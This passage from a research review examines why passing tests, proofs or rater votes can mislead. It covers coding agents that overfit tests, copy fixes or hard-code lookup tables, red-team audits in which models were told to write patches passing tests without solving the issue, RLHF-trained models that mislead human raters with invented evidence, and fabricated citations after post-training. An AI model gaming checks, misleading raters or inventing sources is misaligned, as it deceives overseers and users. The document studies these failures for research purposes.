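Breen and colleagues measured how often this matters for competition problems. They translated the problems into Dafny, had an AI system solve them, and ran the verified solutions on the original tests. Only 32 of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems passed, and six of the 52 to medium problems. All 89 failures came from exceeding the time or memory limit, not from wrong answers. The test software converted the programs from Dafny to Python, which slowed them down, so some might have passed in a faster language.

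## Code tests that pass without testing the requirement

Developers check most software with tests rather than proofs. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and contains assertions, conditions that must hold for the test to pass. Tests written by someone else can be used to check a patch, or code change, that a model has written. A model can also write its own tests and offer them as evidence that its code works.

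### Running a line and checking it

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more. This Python function works out what the customer pays, and its test checks only that the function returns something.

```
def amount_due(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total

def test_amount_due():
    assert amount_due(200) is not None
    assert amount_due(50) is not None
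```

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. The $200 order runs the first two lines of the function's body, and the $50 order runs the first and third. Together they run all three lines, so coverage is 100%.

Mutation score is the share of deliberately broken versions of the program, called mutants, that make at least one test fail. The table compares the test above with two that check the actual amounts.

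| Change to the function | Something is returned | 200 gives 180, and 50 gives 50 | The same, and 100 gives 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return total` becomes `return None` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| `* 0.9` becomes `/ 0.9` | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| `0.9` becomes `1.9` | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| `>=` becomes `<` | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Missed | Missed | Detected |
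| **Mutation score** | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| **Line coverage** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect mutation score shows that the tests detect these changes to the function, but not that the function does what the shop wanted. If the discount should have been 15%, a model that copied its expected values from the function's output would write the same three assertions and still score 100%. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue that the expected output has to come from the requirement, not from whichever program is available.

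Test generators differ far more in mutation score than their coverage would suggest. *Testuary* (2026) describes a system that has a language model write tests, then targets coverage gaps and surviving mutants. Its tests had a mutation score of 98.6%, compared with 68.2% for CoverUp, which guides the model mainly by coverage.

### Failing before the fix and passing after it

A stronger check runs a test on the code before and after a fix, and accepts the test only if it fails before and passes after. Suppose the shop's function originally charged everyone the full price. A test that only asserts that the function returns something would pass on this faulty version, so the check would reject it. The check would accept a test asserting that an input of 200 returns 180, because that test would fail until the function was fixed.

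*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a large-scale pipeline for building training tasks for coding agents. The pipeline collects merged pull requests, which are code changes that a project has accepted, along with the issues they were meant to fix. It separates each fix from its tests and keeps the task only if the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. The team warns that this check does not guarantee that the tests match the written task.

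The check compares only two versions of the program, so it reveals little about other patches a model might write. A patch that adds `if total == 200: return 180` and changes nothing else would also pass the test. If the discount pull request also renamed a heading on the receipt, a test of the heading would fail before the pull request and pass after it without checking the discount.

Tests can also be too strict. In one of the Qwen team's examples, the expected output contained a typo, so a correct patch that spelled the word properly would fail.

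To find such mismatches, the team built a language-model judge that can explore the code and run commands. It decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Against human labels, its F1 score was 90.8% for clarity but only 81.2% for the match with the tests, even when it had examples and the correct patch. Filtering out the tasks it marked as poor improved reinforcement learning results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

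### Passive errors and active exploitation

*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes two ways a bad solution can pass. A passive false positive comes from a gap in the tests, such as an input that nobody thought to check. In active exploitation, the agent looks for a shortcut, such as finding the original fix on the internet. The Qwen team uses the term reward hacking only for active exploitation. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues is broader and depends only on the scores.

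The tests check only the finished code, so they cannot distinguish a copied fix from one the agent worked out itself. A copied fix may be correct, in which case a pass is good evidence that the code works but poor evidence that the agent can solve such problems.

The Qwen team reviewed an agent's attempts at its training tasks and classed 30.0% of them as overfitting to the visible tests. These attempts passed 51.6% of the time, compared with an average of 60.0%, possibly because the agent wrote code for particular tests mostly when it was stuck. The 4.3% of attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72.3% of the time.

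The team then added the quality judge and a monitor for such behaviour. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, the rate of passes obtained by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of the same attempts, the overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer watching only that figure would have thought the agent had got worse.

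### Wrong patches that pass real tests

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often a benchmark's own tests accept a wrong patch. The main audit, first published in June 2026 and later revised, used 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from the Python projects Astropy and Django.

1. Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the correct patch. Its instructions were to write up to three patches that passed the tests without solving the issue.
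2. The benchmark's software ran the tests on those patches.
3. A program compared the text of each passing patch with the correct one, to catch copies.
4. For the rest, another model wrote a script that ran both patches on between six and twelve inputs and compared the results.

At least one patch passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, and the first version of the audit reported a rate of 28.6%. But on three of those tasks, the only passing patches were the correct fix with at most a trivial change in wording. Removing those three tasks left 11, or 22.4%.

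Rajan repeated the audit with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and then withheld the excerpt from the correct patch. The Sonnet 5.5 rows are averages over three runs.

| Model writing the patches | Some patch passes | Some passing patch differs from the correct one | It differs on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
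| Sonnet 5.5, without the excerpt | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may still be correct, because an issue often leaves some behaviour unspecified. The last column is therefore more reliable, although a model also decided which inputs the issue described. Some patches were plainly wrong, including one that handled database security settings only for the exact file names in the test.

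Without the excerpt, 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches were the correct fix, even though the model was supposed to avoid solving the issue. When the correct fix is small, it may be the shortest way to pass. The model may also have memorised some fixes from this public benchmark.

These models were trying to cheat, so the rates describe weaknesses in the tests, not how often agents normally submit wrong code. They also don't show how much the weak tests inflate benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 exploited in its first run was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 passed at all, whether its patch was right or wrong, so most of it seems to reflect how easy the tasks are to pass.

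### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also examined patches from agents that had not been told to cheat. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, trained it on 5,016 attempts by other agents. They kept attempts whose patches passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

Among 873 of these patches, 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix on a case that the issue described. A language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes and most of the others harmless, for example because they returned the same items in another order. Including patches that a second model judged wrong raises the figure to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases. One patch to a code-highlighting library loaded only 400 of its 589 language modules, and another removed security checks from a login service.

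The same method found wrong fixes in 5.4% of patches from a second training set and 2.3% from a third. In two tasks from the third set, the tests checked only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a patch that did not address the issue could still pass.

These audits show that the tests rewarded some wrong code, but not that the trained models became more likely to write it. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* looked for such an effect and found no drift towards wrong programs.

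### How many passing patches are wrong?

Estimates of how often current agents' passing patches fail a requirement vary widely. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on the benchmark DeepSWE and found that 542 (40.3%) behaved differently from the correct patch on a requirement in the instructions. Two language models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of all the patches checked.

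*TestJack*, another audit that Rajan describes, writes new tests for each passing patch and keeps only the tests that the correct patch passes. It rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE and 34.4% of 4,487 attempts across five benchmarks. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but *TestJack*'s figure for DeepSWE is close to Rajan's 40.3% before review. Much of the disagreement may come from deciding when a difference is an error, since new tests can reject a legitimate alternative and a strict review can excuse a real mistake.

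Better tests help, but they don't catch every false solution. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still found a way to pass without solving the problem in 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the repaired version. One of those 23 tasks was to write a program that rewrites search queries, and the model's patch was a lookup table of the 16 queries in the tests.

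*SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between an agent's results on visible and held-out tests. Adding visible tests of how features work together helped when the agent could do the work but lacked feedback, but it could backfire when combining the features was too hard for the agent.

### Tests written to catch a wrong patch

Rajan also asked Sonnet 4 to write tests that would reject the wrong patches from the main audit. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the correct patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. The faults included wrong import paths and assertions that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

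This was harder than ordinary test writing because each test had to distinguish a specific wrong patch from the correct one in a large codebase. The sample covers only 11 tasks and an older model, so 61.9% is not a general error rate for tests written by AI.

Using another model to review the tests worked poorly. In 92 cases, an LLM judge predicted that a test would block a wrong patch, and running the code could verify or refute 61 of these predictions. In 31, the correct patch passed the test and the wrong one failed. In 14, the correct patch failed, and in 16, both patches passed. In the run without an automatic check against the correct patch, the judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

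Running each new test on both patches avoids these errors. It works like the fail-before, pass-after check, with the wrong patch in place of the original code. A later version of Rajan's pipeline used this method to produce a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM's training data.

### Rewards for tests that catch wrong programs

When a model learns to write tests, its reward can include the same two conditions. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describe UTRL, which trains one model to write tests and another to write programs that pass them. A test is valid if a known correct program passes it. The test writer's reward has two parts:

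discrimination = (sampled programs that fail at least one valid test) / (all sampled programs)

validity = (valid tests) / (number of tests or τ, whichever is larger)

reward = λ · discrimination + (1 − λ) · validity

In their example, three of a model's five tests are valid, and those three reject four of six programs, so discrimination is 4/6, or 0.67. The constant τ sets a minimum number of tests, which keeps a single trivial test from scoring full validity. With τ = 10, such a test scores 0.1.

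Ten trivial tests that accept every program would still earn full validity, so λ has to be large enough to make discrimination worthwhile. If λ is 0.5 and τ is 10, those tests score 0.50, while the five useful tests in the example score 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.48. The useful tests score higher only if λ is above about 0.51.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) describes CURE, a method that scores each test separately. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

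Suppose a model has written six correct programs and ten wrong ones. A test that accepts all the correct programs and rejects seven wrong ones scores 7. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts four wrong ones scores −4. A test that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.

CURE counts a program as correct if it passes a set of reference tests. If those tests are weak, some wrong programs will count as correct, and a better test that rejects one of them will lose its reward. UTRL avoids this by using a correct program, but somebody has to supply that program, as the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) also points out.

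Wang and colleagues also trained a model with a simpler reward, which gave 1 whenever all the correct programs passed the test. A trivial test always meets that condition. After this training, wrong programs passed valid tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under CURE. The simpler reward produced weaker tests than CURE did, but it is unclear whether it weakened the model's tests, because the comparison doesn't include the starting model's rate.

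### When correct tests become easier

Liang and colleagues had a model read a programming problem and write five inputs with expected outputs, without seeing any code. They measured how many wrong programs the inputs could expose if every expected output were correct, and how many the tests actually rejected with the outputs the model wrote. Each trained model's figures are averages over three runs.

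| Training | Correct tests | Wrong programs the inputs could expose | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| Rewarded for correctness, 50 steps | 47.0% | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| Also rewarded for exposing wrong programs, 75 steps | 42.5% | 25.3% | 14.2% |

In all three runs, when the model got no reward for exposing wrong programs, it wrote more correct tests but chose less revealing inputs. An easy input is safer because the model is more likely to predict its output correctly. In the shop example, an order of $50 is easier than one of exactly $100.

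This is good evidence that training on correctness moved the model towards easier tests. The tests still became slightly more useful overall, because the improvement in expected outputs outweighed the loss from easier inputs. At 50 steps, tests from the model with the additional reward rejected 13.7% of wrong programs, slightly less than tests from the model without it.

Mutation score can also serve as a reward. In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) give it a weight of 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 to the share of tests that pass on the correct program. They give coverage no weight, reasoning that an assertion such as `f(x) is not None` can run a line without checking its result, but they did not train a version rewarded for coverage to test this.

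Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mutation score from 14.5% to 49.9%. Its statement coverage also rose, from 21.6% to 63.1%, though coverage wasn't directly rewarded. A version rewarded only for mutation score reached just 18.9%. The full method also gave each test credit for the mutants it was the first to detect and added a bonus for short, effective sets of tests. *MIST-RL* (2026), which also rewards individual tests for detecting new mutants, reached 31.3% in the same comparison.

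Tests from these models can then be used to reward a model that writes code. In *ATGen* (2025), a small coding model learned more from tests written by a specially trained generator than from tests written by two other models. If a test-writing model tends to produce weak tests, that weakness could therefore affect the coding model's training.

### Training on coverage or the presence of assertions

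Researchers have trained models on coverage and on the presence of assertions. The two experiments below measured some of the effects but not mutation score, so they do not show whether the tests became better or worse at detecting faults.

*Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues, 2024) examines tests that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, wrote for C# programs. About 31% of the tests had no assertions, and 37% never called the method they were supposed to test. There seems to be no comparable public count for current coding agents.

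The researchers then trained Codex with a reward of 1 for a test containing an assertion, 0 for one without, and −1 for invalid code. A separate model learned to predict these scores and supplied them during training. The share of tests with an assertion rose to as much as 92.8%, but a test whose only assertion was `Assert.IsTrue(true)` would have earned the full reward. The researchers analysed the text of the tests without running them, so they could not tell how many assertions checked anything useful.

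When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, it produced some degenerate tests, which were empty or repeated the same assertions or comments. Fine-tuning the model on good examples first reduced the problem. In a later model rewarded for assertions and calls to the right method, 1.6% of tests had consecutive duplicate assertions, compared with 2.3% for the original Codex.

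The most informative experiment on coverage is in *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its basic reward is −2 if a test crashes, −1.5 if the test expects the wrong output, and, if the test passes, the share of the code's branches that it covers.

This reward favours a trivial assertion over a specific one that might be wrong. With full coverage, asserting that the code returns something scores 1. If the model has a 90% chance of predicting a specific value correctly, asserting that value scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75 on average. Adding a second specific assertion with the same independent chance lowers the average to about 0.53.

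With the basic reward, the model wrote tests mainly for ordinary inputs and missed edge cases. Shi and colleagues increased the reward for covering the last few branches and for testing difficult code. On the benchmark HumanEval+, the untrained model's tests covered 73.2% of branches and had 4.38 assertions on average. Training with the basic reward raised coverage to 94.8% and lowered the average to 3.64 assertions. With the revised reward, the figures were 97.5% and 2.41. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model wrote only as many assertions as it needed for coverage, because each additional one could fail.

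The trained model's tests were still useful, even with fewer assertions. When Shi and colleagues used them to choose among programs written by Llama 3 8B, the chosen program was correct 72.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% using the untrained model's tests and 53.4% choosing at random. Tests that accepted any returned value could improve the choice only by catching crashes and missing results, so many of the trained model's assertions probably still checked specific values.

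Much of the improvement may have come from more accurate tests, since the share that passed on correct code rose from 34.5% to 85.9%. Mutation scores before and after training would show whether the tests also got better at detecting faults. Shi and colleagues suggest adding code mutation in future work to help the tests distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

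## Human raters and reward models that respond to the presence of citations

Many answers cannot be checked with a test or a proof. For these, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. If the raters do not open the cited sources, their votes can reflect only how well supported an answer looks.

### From votes to a reward

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each answer a score, s, and assumes that

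probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The reward model is usually a language model that reads a question and an answer and outputs s. For each pair in the data, training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −ln(probability it gave to the rater's choice)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model assigned the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if it assigned 27%. After training, the reward model's score s becomes the reward for the model that writes the answers.

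Suppose two answers differ only in that one has a citation. Raters who do not open the source prefer the cited answer 60% of the time. Raters who read it prefer the cited answer 80% of the time if the source supports the claim and 20% if it does not. If one rater in ten reads the source, the cited answer gets 62% of votes with a supporting source and 56% with a non-supporting one. The formula converts these to score gains of 0.49 and 0.24, so even a non-supporting citation raises the score. It lowers the score only when more than a quarter of raters read the source.

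Careful raters do not fully solve the problem, because the reward model usually cannot open the source either. Suppose every rater reads the sources, and 80% of the citations in the data support their claims. Cited answers then win 68% of votes overall. Unless something in the text distinguishes the citations that support their claims from those that don't, the reward model learns to add about 0.75 to an answer's score for any citation. Menick and colleagues' GopherCite avoided part of this problem by including the quotation in the answer, where both the raters and the reward model could read it.

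People can also express preferences about citations without seeing any sources. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. They chose medical sentences most often. Training on these choices moved three of five models 9% to 12% closer to people's preferences and the other two slightly further away. Data like this can teach a model where readers expect a citation, but not which source to cite.

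### Crowd users and researchers

Websites called arenas collect preference votes on a large scale. A user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. To find out what influences the votes, researchers add features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(difference in model strength + γ · z)))

Here z is the normalised difference between the answers in a feature such as the number of citations, and γ is the coefficient that best fits the votes. A positive γ means answers with more of the feature tended to win.

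*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web, and *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) collected 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. Both papers used a language model to judge whether the citations supported the text.

| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Public users of the website | 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers |
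| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | See above |
| Length of answer | +0.334 | +0.141 |

In Search Arena, a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56.7%, almost the same as the 57.2% for supporting citations. In SciArena, a one-unit lead in irrelevant or contradicting citations would lower the chance from 50% to 46.2%.

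The Search Arena result is consistent with users seldom opening the links, but it has other possible explanations. Longer answers contain more claims and therefore more citations of every kind, so some of the effect may be a preference for length. Miroyan and colleagues also checked support in only about 800 conversations. Some citations labelled irrelevant were for claims that differed subtly from the source, and even a user who opened the page might miss the difference.

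Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference between the two arenas. Zhao and colleagues gave their researchers an hour of training, and a second expert with a similar background agreed with the first 82% of the time. In Search Arena, three expert annotators agreed with users on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties. Some disagreement is natural there because only the user knows why they asked the question.

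However, an expert can reject a badly cited answer without opening the source. A chemist may recognize a false statement about a reaction from memory and vote against the answer, and the citation attached to that statement probably does not support it. The negative coefficient would then reflect the researchers' knowledge of the subject more than their attention to citations. Zhao and colleagues also combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the researchers could strongly dislike contradicting citations and be indifferent to irrelevant ones without the coefficient showing the difference.

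The answers were more alike in SciArena than in Search Arena, because both models received the same 30 passages and software converted their answers to a plain format. In Search Arena, each system searched on its own, so an answer with more citations may also have drawn on better information. Showing crowd users and researchers the same answers, with only the citations changed, would separate the effect of expertise from these differences.

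### Fewer citations, more sources

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They also used 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions with votes from PhD-level annotators. Raters in both collections could look at the cited sources, but nobody recorded how often they did.

The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it measures as

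diversity = −(sum over sources of p · log₂ p)

where p is a source's share of the answer's citations. An answer that cites four sources once each has four citations and a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, it has eight citations but the diversity is still 2. Eight sources cited once each give eight citations and a diversity of 3.

Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression to estimate overall effects while allowing for differences between models, subjects and types of question. They also controlled for each answer's length and for how much of its content was missing from the other answer. In SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3). A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised it by 1.8 points (0.1 to 3.5).

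This seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for citation count on the same platform. The controls probably explain much of the difference. When diversity is held constant, a higher count mostly means citing the same sources again, which clutters an answer without adding evidence. Adding a new source raises both count and diversity, whose effects partly cancel. An analysis of count alone mixes these cases. Hou and colleagues also excluded ties and answers without citations.

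In ResearchQA, the effects were in the same direction and larger. More citations lowered the chance of winning by 6.5 points, and more diverse sources raised it by 11.7 points. Raters also penalised answers by 10.1 points when their numbered citations did not match the reference list. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 169 comparisons, and the interval for the number of citations almost reaches zero.

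Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims, so these results don't show whether raters rewarded support. A diverse set of sources could reflect thorough research or padding that looks thorough. The effects are also correlations, so an answer might have won for some other quality that tends to accompany diverse sources.

### LLM judges without the sources

Hou and colleagues also had four open models judge the same pairs of answers and asked them to consider, among other things, whether the answers used citations appropriately. The judges could not open the sources. One of them, Skywork, had been specially trained as a reward model. The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation in each feature changed an answer's chance of winning in SciArena, in percentage points. Values in brackets are not statistically significant.

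| Judge | More diverse sources | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) |

All four judges gave diversity about three to four times as much weight as the researchers did. A model trained on such votes might learn to cite many different papers once each, whether or not they support the text. Chen and colleagues' diversity score for the Thomson model has the same weakness.

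Skywork's large penalty for extra citations is evidence that reward models do not always favour them. But on ResearchQA, the number of citations had no significant effect on any of the four judges. The judges also did not significantly penalise mismatches between the citations and the reference list, although spotting a mismatch requires only the answer.

Hou and colleagues then changed the references in one answer from each ResearchQA pair and left the rest of the text alone, which gives better evidence of cause than a correlation. Inserting wrong years or scrambling the words in titles reduced the judges' preference for the answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong past years reduced it more than impossible future years did, which is hard to explain if the judges were assessing whether the references were plausible.

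Another alteration swapped the web addresses within the list, pairing each title with the link to a different paper. Links that worked before would still work but lead to the wrong source. Preference fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. A reward based on these judges would therefore do little to discourage a model from attaching working links to the wrong claims.

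### Do people trust citations they have not checked?

Experiments on trust avoid a problem with the arena studies because the researchers decide who sees which citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some, the citations came from a web search based on the answer. Others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions, so these were usually real pages about something else.

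Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation raised trust, but the difference between one and five could easily be chance. In a regression that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and random ones raised it by 0.268 points less.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their regression supports this only weakly. Subtracting one coefficient from the other leaves a gain of 0.126 points for random citations. Given the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the standard error of that gain is about 0.1, so the gain could be due to chance. The ten ratings from each participant are also not independent, which makes the estimate even less certain.

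Participants did not check the citations on most answers. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see its web address by hovering over it. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) did so at least once, but participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). When they checked random citations, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking therefore seems to have removed the added trust from a random citation, although suspicious participants may have been more likely to check. Checking did not noticeably lower participants' trust in the chatbot's later answers.

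This was also a very light check. Someone who asks about the Moon will notice if the web address is for a recipe site, but the address of a page about the Moon can look fine even if the page does not contain the fact.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger preregistered experiment, with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. They showed people AI-generated search results on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links raised both trust and willingness to share the result, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid or not. The invalid links included broken and invented ones, so an existence check would have caught many of them. Li and Aral did not test working links to irrelevant pages, which would pass such a check.

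The experiments measured trust rather than preference. The presence of a citation also can't help a rater choose between two answers that both have citations, and some developers pay raters to check them. Still, the experiments make it plausible that raters are more likely to vote for an answer with a citation even if they don't open it, which is the assumption behind the 60% in the invented example above.

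### Convincing raters without being right

If a reward model has learned from raters' mistakes, a model trained on its scores could learn to cause more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means collecting preferences, fitting a reward model to them and training a model on its scores.

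In the question-answering task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it on two different rewards, one from a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other from a reward model trained on people's assessments of similar arguments. In the programming task, they rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because student raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

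New raters then assessed answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
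| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were correct about as often as before, so the raters' extra approval was mostly a mistake. The raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong answers misled raters much less often.

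The model sometimes defended a wrong answer with real fragments of the text, which could persuade raters without supporting the answer. Raters had the text, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, they could find the quoted words but could not be sure what the rest of the text said.

The model also invented evidence. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, and the trained model wrongly answered that this would increase publishers' funds. It supported the answer with what looked like quotations full of statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The statistics were about the benefit to national economies, so they would not have supported the answer even if they had been real. The model had invented evidence before training too, but raters found it less convincing. Wen and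 colleagues did not count these cases, so the experiment does not show that either behavior became more common.

On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of the rater's tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed the rater's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters depended more on testing.

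### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since reported two problems in the original code behind the question-answering results. The reward models never received the text that the questions were about, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The code also shortened the text given to the model being trained, which left 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o.

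Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose but accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full text, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again withheld the full text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

The replicators repeated only one of the three settings and used no human raters, so they cannot say whether their model's remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. They did not rerun the programming experiment, but they point out that its software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged dense code for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone.

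The original authors reply that they deliberately limited the information, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in assessing the arguments, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

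The criticism weakens the claim about ordinary training, but it makes the experiment more relevant to citations. A reward model that never receives the text is in the same position as a rater who never opens a source. But the model being trained also lacked most of the text, so it often had no way to find the right answer and could improve only by sounding right, whereas a research agent can read its sources even when the reward model cannot. Chandna and colleagues restored the text to both models, so their result does not show what would happen if only the model writing the answers could read it.

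## A pre-registered test of whether post-training produces fake citations

If raters and reward models favour answers with citations, ordinary training may already have taught released models to invent sources. Naboulsi looked for signs of this in open models that answered from memory, without a search tool. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model.

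A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then post-train it, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Naboulsi compared the base version of each of three models with three checkpoints saved later in training. Two of the models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, followed the recipe in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). After SFT, GPT-4o rates pairs of answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the model learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), without a separate reward model. The last stage rewards the model for correct maths and for following instructions that a program can check. No reward in the recipe explicitly counts citations. The third model, OLMo-2 13B, went through similar stages.

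### Separating inability from incentive

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research, and fall into three groups of 300.

- **Known:** the question is about a heavily cited source.
- **Obscure:** the source exists but has only 2 to 49 citations.
- **Unanswerable:** no such source exists. Naboulsi searched four databases for near matches before accepting each question.

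A model is unlikely to have memorised an obscure source, so it should be about as unable to cite one as to cite a source that doesn't exist. Naboulsi argues that if inability alone explained fake citations, models would behave the same on both groups of questions. If training had rewarded them for looking well sourced, they would behave differently, because the honest answers differ. The registered prediction was that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply on the obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest.

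One step in this argument is weak, because a model that remembers nothing about a source may be unable to tell an obscure question from an unanswerable one. The honest response to both would be "I don't know", and a reward that favoured citations would encourage fabrication in both groups. The predicted pattern would have been evidence of reward hacking, but its absence does not rule out this simpler kind.

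### More fabrication, mostly from more citing

Each of the 12 checkpoints answered every question with four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as clean if it cited nothing. On obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for fully post-trained ones.

However, the base models rarely cited anything. The table shows raw rates for all questions, from the base model to the final one. The last column is the fabrication rate divided by the citation rate, so it is approximate.

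| Model | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Share of citing answers with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | 5.3% → 76.3% | 3.3% → 48.9% | 62% → 64% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% → 84.2% | 9.0% → 40.7% | 48% → 48% |
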